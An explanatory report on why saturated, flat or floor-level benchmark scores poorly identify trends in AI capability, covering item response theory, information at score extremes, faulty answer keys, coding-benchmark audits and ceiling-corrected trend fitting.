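# Can trends in AI capability and risk be estimated from saturated or flat benchmark results?

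## What does it mean to identify a trend from benchmark scores?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) adds to this definition that a community of researchers has to adopt the tasks and the metric as its shared framework for comparison. The score is usually the share of tasks that a system solves. According to the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), developers run benchmarks throughout a model's development because the results come often and cost comparatively little. A line through the scores of successive systems looks like a trend in AI capability.

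The trend line is often flat because the best systems solve nearly everything on the test, or nearly nothing, and each new system scores about the same as the one before. Developers, governments and forecasters still use such lines to judge how fast AI is advancing and how dangerous it is, since they have decisions to make and few other numbers to go by. In the slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out when a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, among the governance decisions that benchmarks drive. They consider the worst case to be a test with known flaws on which every leading model scores near the top, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled.

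### From a score to an ability

A benchmark score describes how one system did on one set of tasks, but most people who quote it want to know about something wider. In *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that capability is always inferred from a score, and that the inference always depends on a theory of what capability is, even if the theory is unstated. They say most AI evaluations rely on classical test theory, which defines capability as the average score a system would get over many similar tests and treats the observed score as that average plus random error. Under this theory, a flat trend in scores means capability is flat too. Flat scores can hide a trend only if ability extends beyond what the test can measure.

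Item response theory (IRT), the family of statistical models behind many adaptive school examinations, allows for that. It gives each AI system a number, its ability, and each task a number on the same scale, its difficulty, and it estimates the two together from successes and failures. In the simplest version the probability p that a system solves a task depends only on the gap between them:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

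This is the logistic curve. A task's difficulty is defined as the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of success. Solving the formula for the gap gives ability − difficulty = ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds of success, measured in logits. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, but its effect on the score depends on how the system's ability compares with the task's difficulty. On a task of difficulty 0, increasing ability from 0 to 1 raises the chance of success from 50% to 73.1%, while increasing it from 4 to 5 raises the chance from 98.2% to 99.3%.

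Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same curve to whole benchmarks, with a slope that reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, the curve is steep, and a modest gain in ability raises a model's score from near zero to near the top. A mix of easy and hard tasks gives a shallower curve that stays informative for longer. The authors describe ability with a single number for simplicity, but acknowledge that it cannot really capture what a model can do. In their results, for example, Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark, and Gemini models did so on one that involves images.

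### Eight models on 200 tasks

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, all of difficulty 0. Eight models appear at half-year intervals, each one logit more able than the last, so ability grows steadily at two logits a year.

| Model | Years since the first | Ability (logits) | Expected score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 11.9% | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
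| 3 | 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | +1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 5 | 2 | +2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | +3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 7 | 3 | +4 | 98.2% | 2.9 |
| 8 | 3.5 | +5 | 99.3% | 1.1 |

Progress in ability did not speed up or slow down, but someone relying on the last column would conclude that it sped up, slowed from the fifth model on and had nearly stopped by the eighth.

In a second hypothetical world, the first seven models are the same but ability stops at +4. The eighth model then has an expected score of 98.2% instead of 99.3%, a gap of 1.1 points, or about two tasks out of 200. Chance alone can move a score by about that much. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(p(1−p)/n) for n independent tasks, or 0.9 points at an expected score of 98.2%. The probability of getting 198 or more tasks right would be about 85% if ability had kept growing and about 30% if it had stopped.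 Such a result would be some evidence for growth, but a weak basis for policy.

If the last step had been three logits instead of one, the eighth model would be at +7, with an expected score of 99.9%. That is only 0.6 points above the score expected under steady growth, again a difference of about one standard error. So the benchmark cannot distinguish steady growth from a halt or a leap.

### Ceilings, floors and scores that bunch in between

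A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a system can get on it, and its floor is the lowest. These need not be 100% and 0%. As Ho and colleagues note, errors in a benchmark can keep even a flawless system below 100%, and random guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question. Results are flat when scores stay nearly constant across successive systems, whether at the ceiling, at the floor, or in between.

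Scores near zero can hide differences in ability just as scores near the maximum can. Two models with abilities of −7 and −6 would each solve, on average, less than one of the 200 tasks, although one is a full logit ahead. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a second-hand account of a real case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. On such a test, a model one release away from having the skill may score zero, just like a model that is nowhere near it.

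*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the maximum. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation. Stagnation can end. The paper cites ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, where a breakthrough in how models work separated the top models' scores.

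Saturation and stagnation are hard to tell apart in practice because nobody knows exactly where a benchmark's ceiling lies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes many leading models as clustered in the high 80s on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and leaves open whether their capabilities have really converged or their developers have optimised toward the same target. If faulty questions put MMLU's ceiling near 90%, the benchmark is saturated, but if the ceiling is close to 100%, the models have stagnated below it. The same uncertainty applies to the count by Akhtar and colleagues, who rate 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly saturated. Their index measures how closely the top scores cluster and treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so some of the 29 may be cases of stagnation.

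### Two measures built on the same curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled humans take to do the task. To estimate a 50% time horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures against the time human experts need, then finds the task length at which the fitted probability of success is 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

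The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the method of Ho and colleagues to combine scores from 41 benchmarks into a single ability score per model. Epoch AI acknowledges that an ECI value means little by itself. The value becomes concrete only through the score it predicts on each benchmark.

### Two worlds, same data

The eight models illustrate an old problem in statistics, called identification. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it uniquely. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the idea in economics, Lewbel (2018) puts this question before estimation, because no method can recover a quantity that even perfect data would leave undetermined. One of his historical examples is from 1915, when the economist Philip Wright pointed out that a curve for pig iron that looked like demand rising with price was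 really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. Collecting more prices and quantities of the same kind would have made the supply curve more precise without revealing the demand curve.

A quantity is identifiable from data if any two worlds that differ in it would produce different data. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call worlds that would produce the same data observationally equivalent. They add that a quantity derived from the unknowns can be identifiable even when the unknowns themselves are not, provided it has the same value in all equivalent worlds.

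The zero of the ability scale is a convention, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no expected score. Ho and colleagues point out that the unit is a convention too, because stretching all abilities and difficulties by the same factor, and flattening the curves to match, leaves the predictions unchanged. A rate of "two units a year" therefore depends on the choice of unit, but the ratio between two rates does not, so an analysis can find that ability is rising twice as fast as last year.

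However, this finding holds only if the response curve is assumed to be logistic. Someone could use a scale that spreads out the high abilities, adjust the response curve to match, and reproduce all eight scores while reporting acceleration. As Lewbel says, identification always requires a model, and here the model includes an assumption about how ability translates into success.

Growth and halt in the example are not strictly observationally equivalent, because they imply different scores, 98.2% and 99.3%. With 20,000 tasks of the same kind, the standard error would shrink to 0.09 points, and the gap between the scores would be about twelve times the standard error. The last step in ability is therefore identifiable in principle but practically unidentifiable, meaning that the data at hand leave it almost unconstrained.

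Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, make that distinction more precisely for models in biology. They call a parameter practically unidentifiable if its confidence interval is infinite on at least one side and further measurements of the same kind would make it finite. Even by this definition, the ability of an AI system that solves all 200 tasks is practically unidentifiable, because a perfect score sets a lower limit on that ability but no upper limit. More informative data can resolve practical unidentifiability, according to *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018), but if the equivalence is exact, researchers have to change the model or measure something else.

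Practical unidentifiability affects published trends. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's time horizons with a model in which growth looks exponential at first and later levels off. METR prefers a plain exponential, and objects that when only the early part of a levelling curve is available, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the plateau. The objection is sound, but it describes practical unidentifiability. It is a reason to distrust any particular estimate of the plateau, but it doesn't show that growth will continue without levelling off.

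### Level, rate, change of rate, date

A "trend" in benchmark data can mean four different things, each of which requires more from the data than the one before. Estimating the level of ability at a given time requires one informative score. For example, a model that solves 73.1% of tasks of difficulty 0 has an ability of about +1. Estimating the rate of growth requires two such scores and the time between them.

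Measuring a change in the growth rate requires ability estimates from at least three points in time. If the estimates have independent errors of the same size, the difference between two of them has a standard error 1.4 times that of a single estimate, and the difference between two successive differences has a standard error about 2.4 times that of a single estimate. Data that clearly show growth may therefore provide little evidence about whether growth is speeding up.

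Estimating the date at which ability crosses a threshold requires all of this plus the threshold's position on the scale. Suppose a worrying task has a difficulty of +8, and the threshold is an even chance of solving it. In the steady world, the eighth model is at +5, and ability reaches +8 a year and a half later. In the world with the leap, the eighth model is at +7, and ability reaches +8 within half a year even if growth falls back to its old rate. In the halted world, ability never reaches +8. A single benchmark result near 99% is compatible with all three cases.

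In a report on Anthropic dated 5 November 2026, METR tried to estimate a change in the rate of progress. Its central figure, as given in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the true figure might be anywhere between 1.3 and 3. It also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

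The result depended heavily on the last few data points. An earlier estimate from Anthropic was 1.7, and the figure rose when METR included models that the company had not yet released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones), the blogger thezvi concedes that the public models alone would still support a different interpretation, in which there was one jump at the model Mythos and the rate was otherwise unchanged.

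Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, took the report to mean that Anthropic had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. In the same month, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of fast progress were failing. He cited the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% success, which grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. Both readings may be right about their own data, since Anthropic's index covers work that is easy to check and Naam's figures come from the messier work of a research company.

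## How much does a score near 100% or 0% say about ability?

One informative score is enough to estimate the level of ability, but how informative a score is depends on its value. On the same 100 tasks, a score of 50% gives an estimate of ability five times as precise as a score of 99% does.

### Information per task

Suppose a model attempts n independent tasks of equal difficulty and has a probability p of solving each. To express the standard error of its score, √(p(1−p)/n), in logits, divide it by the slope of the logistic curve, which is the rise in expected score per logit of ability. Differentiating the curve gives a slope of p(1−p), so

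standard error of ability = √(p(1−p)/n) ÷ (p(1−p)) = 1 / √(n·p(1−p))

Statisticians call p(1−p) the Fisher information that one task carries about ability. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), which uses this quantity to pick the most useful tasks for each AI model, notes that it is highest when p is 50% and approaches zero when success or failure is nearly certain. Graded scoring can extract more from a task, but a pass-or-fail result never carries more than 0.25. For 100 tasks, the formula gives these values:

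| Expected score | Information per task | Standard error of the score | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 5.0 points | 0.20 logits |
| 90% | 0.09 | 3.0 points | 0.33 logits |
| 95% | 0.048 | 2.2 points | 0.46 logits |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1.0 point | 1.0 logit |

The values are the same for scores of 10%, 5% and 1%. Near either end, the score varies less, but ability is harder to estimate. A score of 99% ± 1 leaves ability five times as uncertain as a score of 50% ± 5, despite its smaller margin of error. Estimating ability as precisely as 100 tasks do at 50% would take about 2,500 tasks at 99%.

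Even a standard error of 1.0 understates the uncertainty, because it implies symmetric error. For a model that solves 99 of 100 tasks, the best estimate of ability is 4.6 logits above the tasks' difficulty, but an exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 8.3, so most of the uncertainty is on the upper side.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. The information from each task adds to a total, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of that total. A model of ability +5 has an expected score of 94% on a test with 90 tasks of difficulty 0 and ten of difficulty +5. The ten hard tasks contribute 2.5 units of information and the 90 easy ones contribute 0.6 in total, so the hard tasks provide about 80% of the information about this model's ability.

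Tasks also differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) give the information from a task as a²p(1−p), where p is the system's chance of success and a is how steeply that chance rises with ability. They analysed the results of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that a varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark. Before fitting, they dropped the tasks on which all the models had the same result, because such tasks can't distinguish between the models. These tasks also have no finite difficulty estimate, because if every model fails a task, assuming a higher difficulty always improves the fit.

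Benchmark results carry the least information about the models that people most want to compare. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) calculated how much information benchmark tasks carry at five levels of ability, from the weakest model in the data to the strongest. A large share of the tasks carried almost none, and that share was largest at the two extremes. The paper also found that the usual calculation, which treats the estimated abilities and difficulties as exact, is a poor guide to which tasks are informative. For fairly strong models, its ranking of tasks was negatively correlated (−0.40) with a ranking that allowed for uncertainty in the estimates. This makes it harder to pick out the few useful tasks in an old benchmark.

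### Perfect scores and zeros

A model that solves 100 out of 100 tasks has no finite best estimate of ability. If it solves each task independently with probability p, the probability of this result is p¹⁰⁰, which keeps rising as ability rises, so a higher estimate always fits better.

The result does set a lower limit. If p were 97.0%, a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time, since 0.970¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. With 95% confidence, then, the model's success rate on tasks of this kind is above 97.0%, which puts its ability at least 3.5 logits above their difficulty. It could be 4 logits above or 40. The mirror image holds at the floor: a model that solves none of 100 tasks has a success rate below 3.0% and an ability at least 3.5 logits below the difficulty, with no limit in the other direction. (The same arithmetic applies to risk tests in which no harmful event occurs.)

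A longer test raises the limit slowly. For a perfect score on n tasks, the limit is about ln(n/3) logits, so doubling the number of tasks adds 0.7 logits, and 1,000 tasks give a limit of 5.8. If ability grew by two logits a year, as in the example of the eight models, the test would have to become more than seven times as long each year for the limit to rise as fast.

Some statistical software still reports a finite ability for a perfect score, which requires an added assumption. Wright (1986), in *Bayes' Answer to Perfection*, justified one for school and professional tests on the grounds that whoever gave the test presumably had reason to think it suited the person taking it. A perfect score then implies an ability only slightly beyond the range of the test, according to the guide *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*. This is sensible for a pupil whose teacher chose the exam,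 but much less so for a new AI model on an old benchmark, because developers may run the benchmark for comparison with earlier models, whether or not it suits the new one.

An ability estimate based on a perfect score can depend more on the analyst's prior assumption than on the data. Suppose an analyst assumes, before seeing any results, that ability follows a bell curve centred on the difficulty of the tasks. After 100 successes in 100 tasks, the best estimate of ability is 3.4 logits above the difficulty if the curve has a standard deviation of one logit, and 5.2 logits above it if the standard deviation is three. The first estimate is just below the 95% limit of 3.5. Under either assumption, any two models with perfect scores get the same estimate, however much their abilities differ.

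### When the answer key is wrong

The calculations so far assume a ceiling of 100%. If faulty answer keys lower the ceiling to c, the expected score is c times the logistic curve, and a score of s corresponds to

ability − difficulty = ln(s / (c − s))

Suppose a model scores 88%. Its estimated ability depends on the ceiling:

| Assumed ceiling c | Estimated ability above the difficulty |
|---|---|
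| 100% | 2.0 logits |
| 95% | 2.5 logits |
| 90% | 3.8 logits |
| 89% | 4.5 logits |
| 88% | no finite estimate |

Testing on more tasks of the same kind would not show which row of the table is correct. Even if unlimited testing established that the score was exactly 88%, every row would still fit. The rows are observationally equivalent, which is a worse problem than practical unidentifiability, and they can be told apart only with separate evidence about the answer key. If successive models all score 88% and that is the ceiling, every sufficiently high ability fits each of them, so ability may be constant or rising fast.

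Knowing the rate of faulty answer keys only partly solves the problem. Suppose each of 100 tasks has a 10% chance of a faulty key, nobody knows which tasks are affected, and a model solves 99% of the sound ones. The standard error of its estimated ability is then about 3.5 logits instead of 1.0, because the chance variation in the number of faulty tasks is large compared with the model's few real failures. Finding and removing the faulty tasks would bring the standard error back to about 1.0.

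Developers commonly assume that models miss the last few percent of questions on an old benchmark because the answer key is wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this on fifteen benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems on which leading models scored about 95%. They gave samples of the questions to several models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong by hand, and corrected or removed the bad ones. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures came from faults in the questions or keys.

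The remaining failures were real model errors. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, none of the tested models, which were current in January 2025, scored 100%. For instance, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time when asked which of two events came second. So a plateau near 95% reflected both benchmark noise and real model errors, and separating the two required checking each question.

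*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) points out that in image recognition, capable models fail repeatedly on a mislabeled image, just as they do on a very hard one. So it makes sense that faulty answer keys are concentrated among the failures. As the best models approach the ceiling, faulty keys are likely to cause a larger share of their remaining failures.

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects. In each, a model must write a code change that passes tests it cannot see. After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

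OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description did not specify, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention.

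OpenAI selected tasks that its model tended to fail, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If all 82 were unsolvable and the other tasks were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the organisation runs the benchmark, cites its earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks have errors, which would put the highest possible score between 90% and 95%.

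That disagreement makes a large difference to the estimate of ability. If all the sound tasks are equally hard, a score of 80.9% means an ability 1.7 logits above their difficulty with a ceiling of 95%, but 3.4 logits with a ceiling of 83.6%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over the six months is an improvement of 0.35 logits if the ceiling is 100%, but 1.25 logits if it is 83.6%. The apparent slowdown may therefore be mostly due to scores approaching a ceiling.

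The ceiling also differs between models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. A model trained on the solutions can pass tests that a better programmer who hasn't seen them would fail.

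OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. The percentages in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* are shares of all 731 tasks in the public test. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the 731), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

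The share of broken tasks does not reveal the benchmark's ceiling, because a broken task may be impossible, trivial, or solvable only from memory. The best model had already passed 80.3% of the tasks, more than the 70% that would be possible if the 30% that are broken were all impossible. By October 2026, the highest score that Morph, a vendor that tracks the benchmark, had found among developers' own claims was 89.9%. Scores can exceed 70% partly because some faults make a task too easy. The human reviewers found that tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also mentions that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

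A well-fitting statistical model does not expose these faults either. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* fits the simple logistic curve to the results of 134 systems on all 500 tasks. Given one success and one failure held back from the fit, the curve assigns the success the higher probability about 94% of the time. This is good evidence that ability and difficulty explain most of the results. But if strong systems fail a task because its tests are wrong, the task gets a very high difficulty estimate.

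### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how common saturation is. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by major AI developers, filtered them for sustained use, clear scoring and available results, and added others to cover a wider range of designs. This left them with 60 text-based benchmarks. For each, they compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

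R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 if the gap between the leaders is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 if the gap is large. The paper classes 0.7 and above as high saturation and 0.9 and above as very high. Of the 29 benchmarks that reached at least 0.7, 14 reached 0.9.

These counts depend on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. The paper replaces the number of tasks, n, with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not distort the comparison. A test of 500 tasks then counts as if it had about 22. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. The ordinary standard error would give 0.14 and move the benchmark from the highest of the paper's five categories to the second lowest. In the paper's own check, only 18.3% of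 the benchmarks stayed in the same category under the ordinary standard error, although their order remained similar (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that about half of all benchmarks are saturated.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The index was high for 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but in a regression on all the recorded properties, age and the number of tasks had the most consistent effects. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. For the same gap in scores, a larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index.

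Keeping test questions secret had no measurable effect on saturation, and the authors conclude in the abstract that it has "no protective effect". However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age, though the authors warn that age may still explain some of the difference.

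The index measures whether the leading models can be told apart at one moment. It does not distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench's top scores were around 79%, yet its index is 0.99, higher than that of MATH-500. The index also does not measure how much the models differ in ability. If the MATH-500 problems were equally hard and the answer key had no errors, the one-point gap between the first and fifth models would correspond to a 0.8-logit difference in ability, enough for one model to score 50% and the other 69% on tasks of medium difficulty.

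The index also does not show whether ability is still rising. If five developers always released equally able models, the index would be 1 at every date, whether their scores rose from 20% to 60% or stayed the same.

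## What happens to a fitted trend when scores reach the ceiling or leave the floor?

Fitting a straight line to benchmark scores treats every percentage point as the same amount of progress. In the eight-model example, where ability rises steadily by two logits a year, a line through the first four scores climbs 41 points a year, and a line through the last four climbs 7. Anyone who took these slopes as rates of progress would wrongly conclude that progress had slowed to less than a fifth of its earlier rate.

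A single line through all eight scores climbs 27 points a year and puts the eighth model at 114%. Its slope also depends on how long developers keep running the test. If four more models follow at the same pace, with abilities from +6 to +9, the slope falls to 15 points a year. The slope keeps moving toward zero as a saturated benchmark stays in the analysis longer, no matter how fast ability is growing.

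### The size of the bias in studies of people

Psychologists have the same problem when they test people repeatedly and some reach the maximum score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008) measured the resulting bias by simulation in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*. They generated scores for 200 people on five occasions, with the average rising linearly from 7.5 to 12.5. They then capped the scores and fitted a standard growth model that ignored the cap, repeating this 500 times for each of three caps.

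| Highest possible score | People at the ceiling on the last occasion | Estimated gain (true gain 5.00) | Runs that correctly preferred a straight line to a curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0% | 5.01 | 95.4% |
| 15 | 18% | 4.75 | 34.2% |
| 14 | 29% | 4.52 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 43% | 4.16 | 0% |

The estimated gain was 5% to 17% too small, but the ceiling distorted the shape of the trend much more. With only 18% of people at the ceiling at the last measurement, about two thirds of the runs showed a curve even though the true growth was linear. A ceiling can therefore make the rate of growth appear to change even when the estimate of total growth is nearly right.

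The cap also made people who started high seem to improve less. Under the lowest cap, the estimated correlation between starting level and improvement was −0.60, although the true correlation was zero. If analysts compared AI developers by their gains on a nearly saturated benchmark, the leading developer would also seem to improve less.

This bias can reverse a comparison in real data. Wang and colleagues analysed a memory test in which 608 adults heard the same 12 words four times and recalled as many as they could after each reading. By the fourth trial, 44% of the youngest group had a perfect score, against 16% of the oldest. Under the standard model, the youngest group had the smallest estimated improvement, at 3.57 words compared with 3.81 for the oldest. Correcting for the ceiling made the youngest group's estimated improvement the largest, at 4.30 words compared with 3.96 for the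 oldest.

The bias can be larger when there are only two measurements. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated people tested before and after a change. When 10%, 20% or 30% of them were at the ceiling on the first test, the usual analysis underestimated the gain by about 15%, 28% and 39% respectively. When the spread of true scores was also 50% larger on the second test, the underestimates rose to about 44%, 61% and 72%.

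Larger samples made false findings more common. In simulations with the wider spread and 30% of people at the ceiling on the first test, but no true change on average, the usual analysis showed a statistically significant change in 46% of studies with 100 people and 99% of studies with 500. The intended error rate was 5%. The ceiling cut off more of the high scores on the second test, which made the average seem to fall. A comparison of two generations of AI models could go wrong in the same way if the newer models vary more than the older ones.

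### Corrections for a known ceiling

Removing the perfect scores does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues deleted everyone who ever reached the ceiling, which biased the estimated starting level because it removed the best performers. They also treated ceiling scores as missing, but the estimates stayed biased, since standard methods for missing data do not account for scores that are missing because they are high.

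The correction that worked was a Tobit model, a method for censored data that James Tobin introduced in 1958. It treats a score at the ceiling as evidence only that the true score is at least that high. A score below the ceiling contributes its probability density to the likelihood, and a score at the ceiling contributes the total probability of all true scores at or above it. With this method, Wang and colleagues estimated a gain of 5.00 under every cap, with only slightly more variation between runs.

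Wang and colleagues simulated data that fit the method's two main assumptions exactly, with normally distributed true scores and a known ceiling. They warn that the model can fail if the true scores aren't normally distributed. Comparing groups that start at different levels may also require more measurements. In simulations based on patients' well-being before and after joint surgery, *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* found that a simple Tobit model remained biased for such groups, while a multilevel version with three measurements per patient was unbiased.

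Changing the scale can't replace this kind of correction. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) compared a bounded ability scale with the usual unbounded one in a simulation where about a quarter of people answered everything correctly. The two scales ranked the top fifth about equally badly, because people with identical answers get identical estimates on any scale.

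### Fitting ability instead of percentages

A Tobit model applied directly to benchmark percentages would not correct the eight-model trend, because the gains shrink long before any score reaches 100%. The sixth model's 95.3% is below the ceiling, so a Tobit model would treat it as an uncensored measurement.

Fitting a line to the log-odds of the eight expected scores recovers the true rate of two logits a year. Real scores, however, come from a limited number of tasks. The eighth model has a 26% chance of solving all 200, which would make its log-odds infinite. A common fix is to add half a task to both the successes and the failures. Every perfect score then becomes 6.0 logits, so the estimated trend must flatten at that value once models solve every task. A single failure lowers the estimate to 4.9. An ordinary straight-line fit also gives every model the same weight, although the standard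 error of the ability estimate is about 0.14 logits for the third model and 0.87 for the eighth.

Faulty answer keys create a false plateau on the logit scale too. If they cap the score at 95%, the seven true gains of one logit each appear as 0.99, 0.97, 0.92, 0.81, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.19 logits. The estimated rate falls from 1.9 logits a year over the first four models to 0.8 over the last four, and no model can exceed 2.9 logits. This plateau is easy to mistake for a real slowdown because converting scores to logits was supposed to remove the effect of the ceiling.

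A better method is to model the number of tasks solved directly. For a model released at time t, the chance of solving each task is

p = c / (1 + exp(−(a + b·t)))

where c is the ceiling, a is the starting ability relative to the tasks' difficulty and b is the rate of growth. The binomial distribution then gives the probability of each observed number of successes, and the analyst chooses the a and b that make the results most likely. A perfect score causes no trouble here, because all the models share one line and the other scores keep its slope finite.

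If c is known to be 100% and the true rate is 2 logits a year, the standard error of the rate estimated from all eight models is about 0.10 logits a year. But nearly all of that precision comes from the earlier models and depends on assuming that the rate never changed. The same method applied to only the last three models has a standard error of about 0.8 logits a year.

If c is unknown, the analyst can estimate it together with a and b, but then a lower ceiling and faster growth can explain the same scores. Suppose that the true ceiling is 95%, so the last four models have expected scores of 83.7%, 90.5%, 93.3% and 94.4%. The implied gains in ability depend on the ceiling the analyst assumes:

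| Assumed ceiling | Gain from model 5 to 6 | From 6 to 7 | From 7 to 8 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94.5% | 1.07 | 1.23 | 2.20 | speeding up |
| 95% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | steady |
| 96% | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.52 | slowing down |
| 100% | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.19 | nearly stopped |

Moving the assumed ceiling by half a point changes the fitted trend from steady growth to acceleration. With 200 tasks, the standard error of a score near 94% is about 1.6 points, so we can't tell from the scores which ceiling is right.

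For these four models, estimating the ceiling along with the rate doubles the standard error of the rate, from about 0.75 to 1.5 logits a year. For all eight, the error rises only from 0.12 to 0.15, because the early models scored far below the ceiling and largely determine the slope. Old scores therefore help estimate the average rate, but they can't show whether the rate has changed recently.

### Do gains really move toward harder tasks?

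Ceilings and floors can also make progress appear to move from easy tasks to hard ones. METR's time-horizon data include tasks that take skilled humans from under a minute to more than four hours. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups these tasks by length and measures how fast success rates rose before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. The paper uses that release to mark the start of the era of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

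They then fitted a Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, and calculated the gains it would predict for the later period. All figures are percentage points per year:

| Time a human needs | Observed before September 2024 | Observed after | Predicted after, with one rising ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1–4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4–15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
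| 15–60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1–4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

Scores rose fastest on tasks of one to four minutes in the earlier period, and on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes in the later one. A single rising ability would produce the same shift, because scores always rise fastest on tasks that AI systems currently solve about half the time, and those tasks get longer as ability grows. The shift alone therefore doesn't show that systems became better at hard tasks in particular.

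The predicted gains only roughly match the observed ones. On tasks of one to four minutes, the predicted gain is nearly twice the observed one. A ceiling below 100% on those tasks could explain the difference. On tasks of over four hours, the observed gain is larger than predicted, so Meng and colleagues tested separately whether newer models have an extra advantage on hard tasks.

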